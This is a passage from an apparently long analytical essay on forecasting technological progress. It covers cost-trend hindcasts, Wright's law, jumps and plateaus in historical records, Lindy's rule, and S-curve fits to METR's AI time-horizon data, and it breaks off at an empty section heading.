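2. The forecast is today's y plus μ̂τ, where the estimated drift μ̂ is the average of the last m changes.
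3. Subtracting one from the other gives the error: τ(μ − μ̂) plus the sum of the future shocks.
4. Each shock has a variance of K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so the future shocks contribute τK².
5. The estimate μ̂ averages m past shocks, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the wrong drift contributes τ²K²/m.
6. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m).

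Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, about the figure for solar panels, and the forecaster uses 15 yearly changes to predict ten years ahead. Then τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/15, or 16.7, and the typical error in the logarithm is 0.15 × √16.7, or 0.61. The forecast will therefore typically be wrong by a factor of e^0.61, or about 1.8, in either direction. If 0.15 were instead the scatter around a fixed line, a forecast from a line fitted to the same data would be off by a factor of only about 1.2.

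The table gives the typical error for other horizons and other amounts of data, again with yearly shocks of 0.15.

| Past yearly changes | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.17 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Drift known exactly | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

A longer record barely improves a forecast for next year, but it greatly improves one for 20 years ahead. When the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, the error in the estimated drift is as large as the error from random future changes. At longer horizons, the drift error is the larger of the two.

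### How well the forecasts did

In the hindcasts, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Such runs, called positive autocorrelation, let shocks build up faster and make the recent average a worse guide to the long-run drift. When Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula for these runs, it matched the errors at horizons from one to 20 years. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the size of the adjustment to fit the errors, and it assumes stronger runs than they measured directly in the data. The adjustment raises the typical error in the example from a factor of 1.8 to about 2.3.

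Longer records gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record that could be tested on a reasonable number of technologies. This suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless. More than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although far fewer series were long enough to test this.

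An error of this size matters more when a technology improves slowly. At solar's rate, costs fall about threefold in ten years, so with a typical error of a factor of 1.8, the actual fall would be somewhere between 1.5-fold and fivefold. The cost of a transistor fell faster, by nearly 150-fold per decade, with yearly shocks of 0.24. On the same assumptions, the typical error is a factor of 2.7, which is small compared with the trend. For aluminium, the ten-year trend is a fall of about 18 percent and the typical error is a factor of 1.4, so the metal could easily become more expensive.

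Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Continuing the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030, but they estimated about a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. The data on the other 52 technologies leave the central estimate unchanged and mainly add this kind of probability, which a plain trend line does not give.

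The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in METR's trend. In the sample, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. If that relationship extends to a time horizon that doubles every seven months, the yearly shocks would have a standard deviation of about 0.9. With seven years of data, a forecast five years ahead would then typically be off by two to three years' worth of progress. The estimate is rough because the size of the shocks is inferred from data on costs, and because the time horizon has improved faster than even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample.

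### Does cost depend on time or on production?

In the general form of Moore's law that these studies use, cost depends only on the date. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under *Wright's law*, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. As a formula, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w sets how fast costs fall. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

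Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. It was flexible enough to fit random variation in the data, a problem known as overfitting. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the most predictable products.

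Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Moore's law and Wright's law might be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially over time, cost also follows Wright's law. For example, in the data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), the cumulative production of solar panels grew by 0.318 a year in natural logarithms and their cost fell by 0.121. Dividing the second number by the first gives a Wright's law exponent of w = 0.38, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 23 percent. Because cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, a forecaster could also describe this as a fall of 11 percent a year.

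Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used manufacturers' actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Despite this large advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative production is a running total, so a good or bad year barely changes it, and in most of these industries it grew almost as steadily as time passed.

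The two laws make different predictions when production stops growing. If solar manufacturers kept making panels at a constant rate, Moore's law predicts that the cost would still fall by about 70 percent in ten years, and by another 70 percent in the ten after that. Wright's law predicts a fall of about 45 percent in the first decade and only 20 percent in the second, because each doubling of cumulative production would take longer than the last. Under Wright's law, costs level off when demand stops growing, even if engineers are far from a physical limit. This suggests another reason why supersonic airliners stayed expensive, since their makers built only 14 Concordes for sale and had little chance to learn.

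But these data can't show that production causes costs to fall. Cheaper products also sell better, so lower costs must account for some of the increase in production. Lafond and colleagues also cite research that found large improvements in technologies that manufacturers had hardly begun to produce. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of irregular production to settle the question. Forecasting costs with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production.

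### How often do trends jump?

The shocks in the cost data were mostly moderate, and Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of years more extreme than a normal distribution would predict. The group AI Impacts looked for extreme cases to learn whether AI might suddenly jump ahead of its trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. If a record has been rising by two units a year and a new machine beats the five-year-old record by 200 units, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

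One study examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, 15 had a large jump, and 12 had a large and robust one. Nuclear weapons, for instance, produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. In an average trend, large, robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of the new data points but contributed 14 percent of the total progress.

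These shares are much too high to serve as base rates for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain a jump, so they treat their results as a loose upper limit.

Comparisons within the sample may tell us more. The researchers sorted the trends by what they measured, as the table shows.

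| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were common in single features and rarer in measures closer to what people wanted from the product. A builder can make one ship or tower enormous by spending enough on it, but making ships or buildings in general more useful usually takes many separate improvements. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern because they brought no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. The third group has only six trends, so the difference could partly be chance.

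The number of jumps also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The tonnage of the British navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 when measured against linear or exponential trends. It never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress when measured against a hyperbolic curve, which grows faster than an exponential. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in tonnage but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

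Two of the areas involved AI. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Error rates in image recognition also had no such jump in 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won the field's main contest and helped start the current wave of AI. The image recognition comparison is weak, because the contest had only two earlier years of results from which to draw a trend.

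### Progress in steps

Smaller steps may be common even in trends without a dramatic jump. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. "Punctuated equilibrium" is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they took the level reached by the top 1 percent of each year's products and tracked the best level so far. They counted a rise of more than about 26 percent over the previous best as an advance.

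Among 29 capabilities examined closely, there were 63 periods of advance, of which 49, or 78 percent, lasted for a single year of data. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79 percent of the improvement, measured in logarithms. If progress had been perfectly steady, it would have supplied a third.

Part of this pattern comes from the method. A record can only rise or stay flat, so a graph of records looks like a staircase even if the underlying progress is fairly smooth. A window chosen because it starts with a large gain will tend to have most of its gain at the start. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they haven't compared their results with a model of smooth progress, and that gaps in the data can make several years' improvement look like a single year's. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that a flat year or two in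 a series of records is the start of a plateau.

They also tried to predict the steps, using 204 capabilities. One model used only each record's past, such as its recent growth and the time since its last advance. A second model added twenty facts about the market, including the number of products and how strongly manufacturers competed. The extra facts made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the larger model put the chance of an advance between 20 and 30 percent, an advance followed only 11 percent of the time. As in the study by Nagy and colleagues, the extra information hurt because the model learned patterns that didn't last. But the catalogues contain no prices or sales, so better information about demand might still help.

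### Forecasting AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for AI models. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested forecasts of benchmark scores. They gave each model, unchanged, questions from different years, such as ones about newer scientific papers or patents, and checked whether its past scores predicted its score on the next year's questions. They didn't follow progress from one AI model to the next.

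Across 19 models and 12 sets of questions, predicting from only the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth, and methods that also modelled the trend, including a simple straight line, did better still. Older scores were worse predictors. The random walk also starts from the most recent level instead of a long-run average. But this test can't show whether new models will keep improving, because none of the models in it changed.

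Testing that would take long series of AI scores in stable units, which are hard to find. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 AI systems and 12 benchmarks. Costa argues that a date forecast from such scores depends on how the forecaster joins different tests and versions together, as well as on the choice of curve. The cost studies had a milder form of the same problem. A kilowatt-hour of electricity hardly changes over time, but television sets became much better over the course of a series, so the fall in their price understates the progress.

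### What is missing from the samples

Most of these data are costs, which several studies chose because they are comparable across very different products. Top performance may behave differently. The cost of an airline seat could fall for decades while aircraft flew no faster, and cost data would show only steady progress. The success of extrapolation in these studies is therefore better evidence about the future price of AI computing than about what the best models will be able to do.

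The samples also lean towards a few industries. Chemicals, plastics and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies in the study by Farmer and Lafond, and computer hardware only four. Most of the chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they don't test forecasts against the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the price of a raw material for many of these products.

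Survivorship is a more serious problem, because technologies that failed early rarely leave a usable record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, which excluded products abandoned sooner. The data also come largely from published studies of falling costs, and researchers had less reason to publish data on costs that stayed flat. Lafond and colleagues warn that this probably biases their sample strongly, and they also left out a product whose output hadn't grown.

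Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they judged each one by its complete record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. A product whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back could be dropped, which would remove its forecasting errors from the sample.

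Forecasts of how widely people will adopt a technology have a similar weakness. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves to 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of two of actual adoption, even when made decades ahead and when adoption was only 5 percent of its eventual level. But all 120 technologies had completed most of their growth by the time of the study. A forecaster looking at a technology with few users doesn't know whether it will grow as they did.

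The hindcasts probably make extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is, because they tend to miss technologies that improved quickly for five or ten years and then stalled or disappeared. Those technologies are the most likely to have a record too short for these studies or a trend too weak to pass their tests. The hindcasts also miss inventions that never found a market, but those are a poor comparison for AI, which has already improved rapidly for years and has more than a billion users.

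## How long do trends last before they level off?

Forecasts that extend a trend go most badly wrong when the trend stops, so it helps to know how long trends usually last. We can estimate this by measuring how long many past trends lasted, or by reasoning from the current trend's age alone, as if we knew nothing else about it. The two methods give rather different answers for AI.

### Timing old trends

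AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) tries the first method. Its main author, Jeffrey Heninger, examined eleven series of performance data, some from a 1981 book by Devendra Sahal and most from the group's earlier study of sudden jumps. He found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

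| Measure | Years covered | Start of each plateau, with its length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30, unfinished) |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10, unfinished) |
| Record altitude reached by people | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53, unfinished) |
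| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Energy of particle accelerators | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Most intense artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Capacity of fibre-optic cables | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

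The record for light intensity grew at the pace closest to that of AI progress. Lasers helped raise it by ten orders of magnitude in the 16 years before 1976. That is about 33 doublings, or one every six months, slightly faster than METR's time horizon, which doubles every seven months. The record then didn't rise again for 19 years.

Heninger suggests several possible causes of plateaus. Some are physical limits, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine. Prices can also remove the reason to improve something, as when cheap fuel makes an efficient tractor less valuable. Governments may regulate a technology, or researchers may move to other work, as many did in the Second World War. Sahal himself thought that progress stops when engineers have improved one basic design as far as they can, and resumes when somebody introduces a new one. Jet engines restarted progress in the land speed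 record this way in the 1960s.

Progress had resumed after 15 of the 18 plateaus by the time the data stopped, and the longest of the other three has since ended too. *Artemis II astronauts break Apollo distance record on historic flyby* (Strickland, 2026) reports that on 6 April 2026 the crew of Artemis II flew farther from Earth than the 248,655 miles Apollo 13 reached in 1970. But Live Science's *The Artemis II astronauts have just flown farther from Earth* gives the expected maximum as 252,760 miles, less than 2 percent more than the old record after 56 years. A new record can technically end a plateau even when there has been little progress.

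### Problems with the averages

Heninger picked out the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis. He counted two for particle accelerators, for instance, although progress there only slowed. Short bursts and pauses are also hard to see on a chart covering a century, which may be why no period in the survey is shorter than five years.

The plateaus aren't independent of each other. Nine of the series cover 1943, and six of those nine were on a plateau that year. World War II probably started or prolonged several of these plateaus, though the altitude record had stalled in 1935 and bridge spans in 1937, before the war began. A forecaster who expects no world war should therefore expect somewhat fewer plateaus. The choice of series may also have inflated the number of plateaus, since AI Impacts originally collected most of them because they looked likely to contain jumps, and a record that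 rises in jumps stays flat in between.

Unfinished periods distort the averages in the other direction. The tractor plateau counts as 30 years only because Sahal's data end in 1970, and it may have lasted much longer. The land speed series ends with the record set in 1997, so the survey leaves out the plateau that followed, which had lasted 26 years by 2023.

A simple correction is to divide the total years by the number of periods that ended. The 18 plateaus add up to 376 years and 15 of them ended, which gives an average length of 25 years. The 23 periods of progress add up to about 460 years, in which progress stopped 18 times, or once every 26 years. If the chance of stopping is the same every year, it is about 4 percent a year. A trend then has about an 8 percent chance of stopping within two years and about a 24 percent chance of stopping within seven.

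### Lindy's rule

The physicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. He had come at no particular moment in the Wall's history, so he reasoned that there was a 50 percent chance he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. The Wall would last another three times its current age if he was at the start of that half, or another third of its age if he was at the end. He told a friend that it would probably last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

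Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature*, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position, in this case their position in time, is not special. It leads to *Lindy's rule*, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the rule in 1982 after Lindy's, a delicatessen from an anecdote about the length of comedians' careers.

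For a trend that has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within s more years follows in four steps.

1. Let T be the trend's total lifespan, which nobody knows yet. If we come across the trend at a random point of its life, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The trend ends within s more years if T is less than t + s.
3. That is the same as t/T being greater than t/(t + s).
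4. A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 exceeds t/(t + s) with probability 1 − t/(t + s), which equals s/(t + s).

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so the trend's median remaining life equals its present age. The chance that its remaining life is at least twice its present age is one third, and the chance that it is at least three times its present age is one quarter.

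In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the rule to AI. He dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22 percent, or 2/(7 + 2). He also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because very long lifespans don't become unlikely fast enough. Each doubling of the maximum lifespan considered adds about 0.7 times the present age to the average, and the rule has no upper limit on lifespan.

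The 22 percent chance that AI's trend ends within two years assumes that the trend's median remaining life equals its present age, seven years. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the median and average remaining life can't both equal the present age. For the average to equal it, the chance of surviving s more years has to be the square of t/(t + s), where t is the present age. The median then falls to 2.9 years, and the chance that AI's trend ends within two years rises to 40 percent. Gott's argument supports the median version, so 22 percent is the right figure if one accepts the argument.

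### Testing the rule on aircraft

The airspeed record is a good test of Lindy's rule because we know when it stopped rising. In 1940 powered flight was 37 years old, so the rule gave a median of 37 more years of progress, until 1977. The last official record was set in 1976. But somebody who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected progress to continue for another 73 years, until 2049, when in fact it had just stopped.

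The rule's success in 1940 isn't really evidence for it. April of that year was the halfway point between the Wrights' first flight and the final record, and the rule is right at the halfway point of any trend. If someone had made an estimate every year, half would have been too short, all of them made before that point, and the other half too long.

Ord proves that this holds for lifespans of any kind. If we estimated every year that each person's remaining life would equal their present age, half of the estimates would be too high and half too low. Statisticians would call such estimates well calibrated, but they can still be very inaccurate. For example, a six-month-old baby would be expected to live another six months, and a ninety-year-old another ninety years.

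The same problem weakens Gott's tests, which predicted with 95 percent confidence that a thing would last between 1/39 and 39 times its present age from then on. On the day his Nature article appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the range. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that the range also held for about 94 percent of the 313 world leaders in power that day. But Gott calculated that it would hold for 96 percent of all the people alive in 1993 too, and it is a poor way to predict when a particular person will die. The range is also extremely wide. For a seven-year-old AI trend, it runs from about two more months to 273 more years.

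### When age is informative

The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that Gott's derivation goes wrong once we know the trend's age. He accepts that half of all observers see a thing in the first half of its life. But that is true of observers at all ages taken together, and need not be true of those who see it at eight years, or at 73. Knowing the age only rules out shorter lifespans. Any further estimate of the lifespan has to come from what we already believed about how long such things last.

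Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, considers a woman on her fiftieth birthday. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The rule fails here because human life has a typical length, and Caves concludes that it suits only things with no known time scale. Guinnessy and Rodgers (2000), in *Physicist Refuses To Bet on the Dogs*, report that Caves offered Gott a bet on the lifespans of six dogs and Gott declined. Gott replied that the formula works for dogs in general, but not for a group picked because they are the youngest or oldest.

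Ord gives a better reason for using the rule on technology. Suppose a trend has the same chance k of ending each year. If we know k, the trend's age is irrelevant, just as the age of a radioactive atom is. But if we don't know k, a long life is evidence that k is small. If k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum K, the average chance of surviving t years is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which is close to 1/(Kt) when t is large. Dividing the chance of surviving t + s years by the chance of surviving t years gives the chance that a trend that has lasted t years will last s more. This is about t/(t + s), which is Lindy's rule.

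This version doesn't assume that we are observing the trend at a random moment. It also shows when the rule should fail. If we are sure that k is above some minimum, the advantage of age eventually wears off. If the yearly chance of ending rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age, there is no advantage at all. A technology approaching a hard physical limit may be in this position, in which case a long record of progress is no reason to expect the trend to last longer.

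### Choosing the starting date

To apply the rule to AI, we need the trend's age, which depends on when we think it began. The table shows the results for three possible starting points.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Median remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's contest win, 2012 | 14 years | 14 years | 13% |
| GPT-2, the first model on METR's chart, 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
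| The switch to faster doubling, about 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |

These three estimates are really of different things. In general, the rule estimates when a trend will change, and the change may not be a plateau. The trend that began in 2024 could end by going back to doubling every seven months, which would still be very fast progress. A change may also be an acceleration, as in 1956, when airspeed records began to rise eight times as fast. The chance of a plateau is therefore lower than 22 percent, because that figure includes other kinds of change.

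### When people notice a trend

Gott would not use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see the start of the marriage, not a random moment in it. Monton and Kierland make the same point about geysers in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. If a tour bus takes you to see a geyser start erupting, the few minutes it has been going are no evidence of how long it will last, because you would have seen those minutes in any case. But if you come across a geyser by chance and it has been erupting for the same few minutes, that is some evidence of how long it will continue.

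People don't come across technological trends at random, because they start plotting them when progress is fast and lose interest when it stops. Boeing's engineers published their forecast of supersonic travel in 1962, when the airspeed trend was 59 years old and had only 14 years left. By Lindy's rule, the chance that it would end so soon was 19 percent. Gordon Moore drew his line in 1965 through data that went back only to 1959, and transistor counts are still rising 61 years later. By the same rule, the chance that the trend would last this long was 9 percent.

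Attention came late in one case and early in the other. Monton and Kierland argue that observing a process at a special moment matters only if such moments tend to fall at a particular stage of it. Nobody has shown whether fast progress attracts forecasters mostly early or mostly late in a trend. So we know it is false to assume that we are observing AI progress at a random moment, but we don't know which way to correct for it.

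### When something else is known

Gott agrees that better information should replace the rule, and his estimates of how long Bill Clinton would stay in office show how much difference it makes. On the day the Nature article was published, Clinton had been president for 127 days. Gott's formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days, with 95 percent confidence. The terms served by earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional rules and the chances of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more days.

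Critics think this concession leaves the rule with very few uses. Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) objects that the rule assumes we have no relevant information beyond a single observation, which is rarely true. The philosopher Elliott Sober advised anyone without data to collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that we sometimes have to guess before we have data, and that age often remains useful afterwards. For example, we can start from what we know about marriages in general and still expect a couple who have been together for decades to outlast one who met last month.

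The altitude record shows that specific knowledge can easily outweigh a trend's age in a forecast. When Heninger published his survey in 2023, the plateau had lasted 53 years, so Lindy's rule implied a 5 percent chance that it would end within three years. But NASA had already named the crew that would fly around the Moon, and anyone who knew this would have put the chance much higher. Similarly, an analyst in 1976 could see that turbojets were near their limit and that air forces had stopped ordering faster aircraft. Both facts were far more useful for forecasting aircraft speeds than knowing that progress had lasted 73 years.

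### Comparing the two answers

A seven-year-old trend has about an 8 percent chance of stopping within two years according to the survey, and a 22 percent chance according to Lindy's rule. A more direct comparison uses Heninger's dates, which include 19 periods of progress that lasted more than seven years. By Lindy's rule, about half of them should have stopped by their fourteenth year. Only five did, and two more were still under way at ten and eleven years when the data ended. Trends that had reached AI's present age therefore tended to last longer than the rule predicts.

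Part of that difference probably comes from survivorship. AI Impacts and Sahal needed long records, as the cost studies did, so the survey's 8 percent is probably too low. Lindy's rule has the opposite weakness because it ignores what we know about other technologies, many of which improved for decades. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI except its age could reasonably start between the two figures, which would make a change within two years unlikely but a change within the next ten or fifteen quite likely.

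## Can curve fitting show in advance where a trend will bend?

Lindy's rule is based only on a trend's age. A forecaster who expects an S-curve can instead use the trend's shape, by fitting a logistic curve to the data so far and reading off its ceiling and inflection point. Researchers have tried this several times for AI, and their estimates of the inflection point range from 2024 to far in the future.

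### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

A logistic curve, y = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d)), has a ceiling K, an inflection point m and an initial doubling time d. Far below the ceiling, the curve is approximately an exponential with doubling time d, and K and m affect it only through the combined value K · 2^(−m/d).

1. Long before m, the term 2^(−(t − m)/d) is much larger than 1. Ten doubling times before m, for example, it is 1,024.
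2. Dropping the 1 therefore changes very little, and leaves y ≈ K · 2^((t − m)/d).
3. This is the same as y ≈ (K · 2^(−m/d)) · 2^(t/d), which is plain exponential growth from a starting level of K · 2^(−m/d).
4. Early data can show the doubling time and the starting level. But if K doubles and m moves one doubling time later, the starting level stays the same, so the data can't separate a low, early ceiling from a high, late one.

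Statisticians say that the ceiling, K, and the time of the inflection point, m, are not separately *identifiable* from data collected well before the curve bends. For the same early growth, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the inflection point by only about ten doubling times.

The curve falls further below the exponential as it rises. Dividing the exact formula by the approximation in step 2 gives 1 / (1 + 2^((t − m)/d)), which equals 1 − y/K. At a tenth of its ceiling, the curve is exactly 10 percent below the exponential, and its growth rate has also fallen by 10 percent. The table assumes an initial doubling time of four months, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon.

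| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time (months) | Months until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 | 27 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 | 13 |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 | 0 |

Thirteen months before the inflection point, a forecaster would have to notice a gap of 10 percent. AI measurements are much too rough for that. METR (2026) puts the usual error in its measure at about a factor of two in either direction for a single model, and adds that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 percent or 20 percent better than the last. The gap in the table doesn't reach a factor of two until the inflection point.

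Combining many models reduces the error, but the trend also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 107 to 161. That interval is too wide to detect a 10 percent slowdown. The trend could also bend just because the tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows whether difficulty for AI will keep rising steadily with task length beyond the present range.

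Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of trend to METR's results. One was steady exponential growth, two allowed growth to accelerate, and one was an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. AI reaches a time horizon of one working month in September 2028 with steady growth, and in November 2027 with the faster of the two accelerating trends. With the S-curve, it almost never reaches that horizon. A METR researcher objected that AI models from before 2023 would count against some of these trends. Moss added the older models, and all four trends still fitted about equally well.

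### Fitting half a curve

Logistic fits become useful once the data cover enough of the curve. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data to find out how much is enough. They found that if the data cover at least half of the rise and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the fitted ceiling will be under 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95 percent.

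Data that cover half of the rise extend to the inflection point, where the curve starts to flatten. Once the flattening has started, the rule therefore helps a forecaster estimate how much growth remains, but it doesn't help predict when the flattening will start. The rule also requires far more accurate data than METR's.

Modis, who had by then fitted more than 15,000 logistic curves to real data, warns that the fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and noisier data allow them to flatten it earlier and lower. To compensate, he fits each series several times, with different weights on the data points, and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low after ten years. He defends the forecast because the error was within the range he had expected, which is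 a fair defense, but the forecast was only a modest success.

The same article contains a much worse forecast. Modis suggested that Microsoft might have filled half of its niche, and he favoured a curve on which its revenue was near its peak and would later decline. Microsoft's revenue rose from about $51 billion in its 2007 financial year to about $282 billion in 2025, more than tripling after inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it effectively became a different company. Its move into cloud computing might qualify, but such a broad exception makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

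### The Wharton study

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues published their S-curve for AI, fitted to the 15 models that METR had labelled as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had fitted a logistic curve to its earlier data and, according to Ge and colleagues, found an inflection point far in the future. Such a large disagreement is to be expected if the data can't determine the curve's ceiling.

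A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes, so the mid-2025 inflection point of their curve implies a ceiling of between three and four hours.

The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 square minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison is unfair to the exponential, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted their curve to minutes and METR fitted its line to logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10 percent miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while a miss by a factor of two on GPT-4, at about five minutes, adds only about 30. The S-curve also had three adjustable numbers to the exponential's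 two, and both were scored on the data used to fit them.

Ge and colleagues knew that a good fit could not show whether progress would slow, so they also proposed a reason for a slowdown. In their second model, AI's time horizon is γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning), where γ₁ sets the overall scale and γ₂ sets how much reasoning adds. Base ability comes mostly from larger models and more training data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024.

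In the model, each ability follows its own logistic curve, with an estimated inflection point of November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The mean squared error was 204 with the logistic curves, 512 with flexible curves called splines, and 2,875 with exponentials. But the model had only about 14 months of data on reasoning, and the estimated inflection point for reasoning was still in the future, where such estimates are least reliable.

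The study's abstract says the data do not support exponential growth, even in the short term, but the main text calls continued exponential growth plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but repeats that the study is not a rigorous forecast.

### What later models showed

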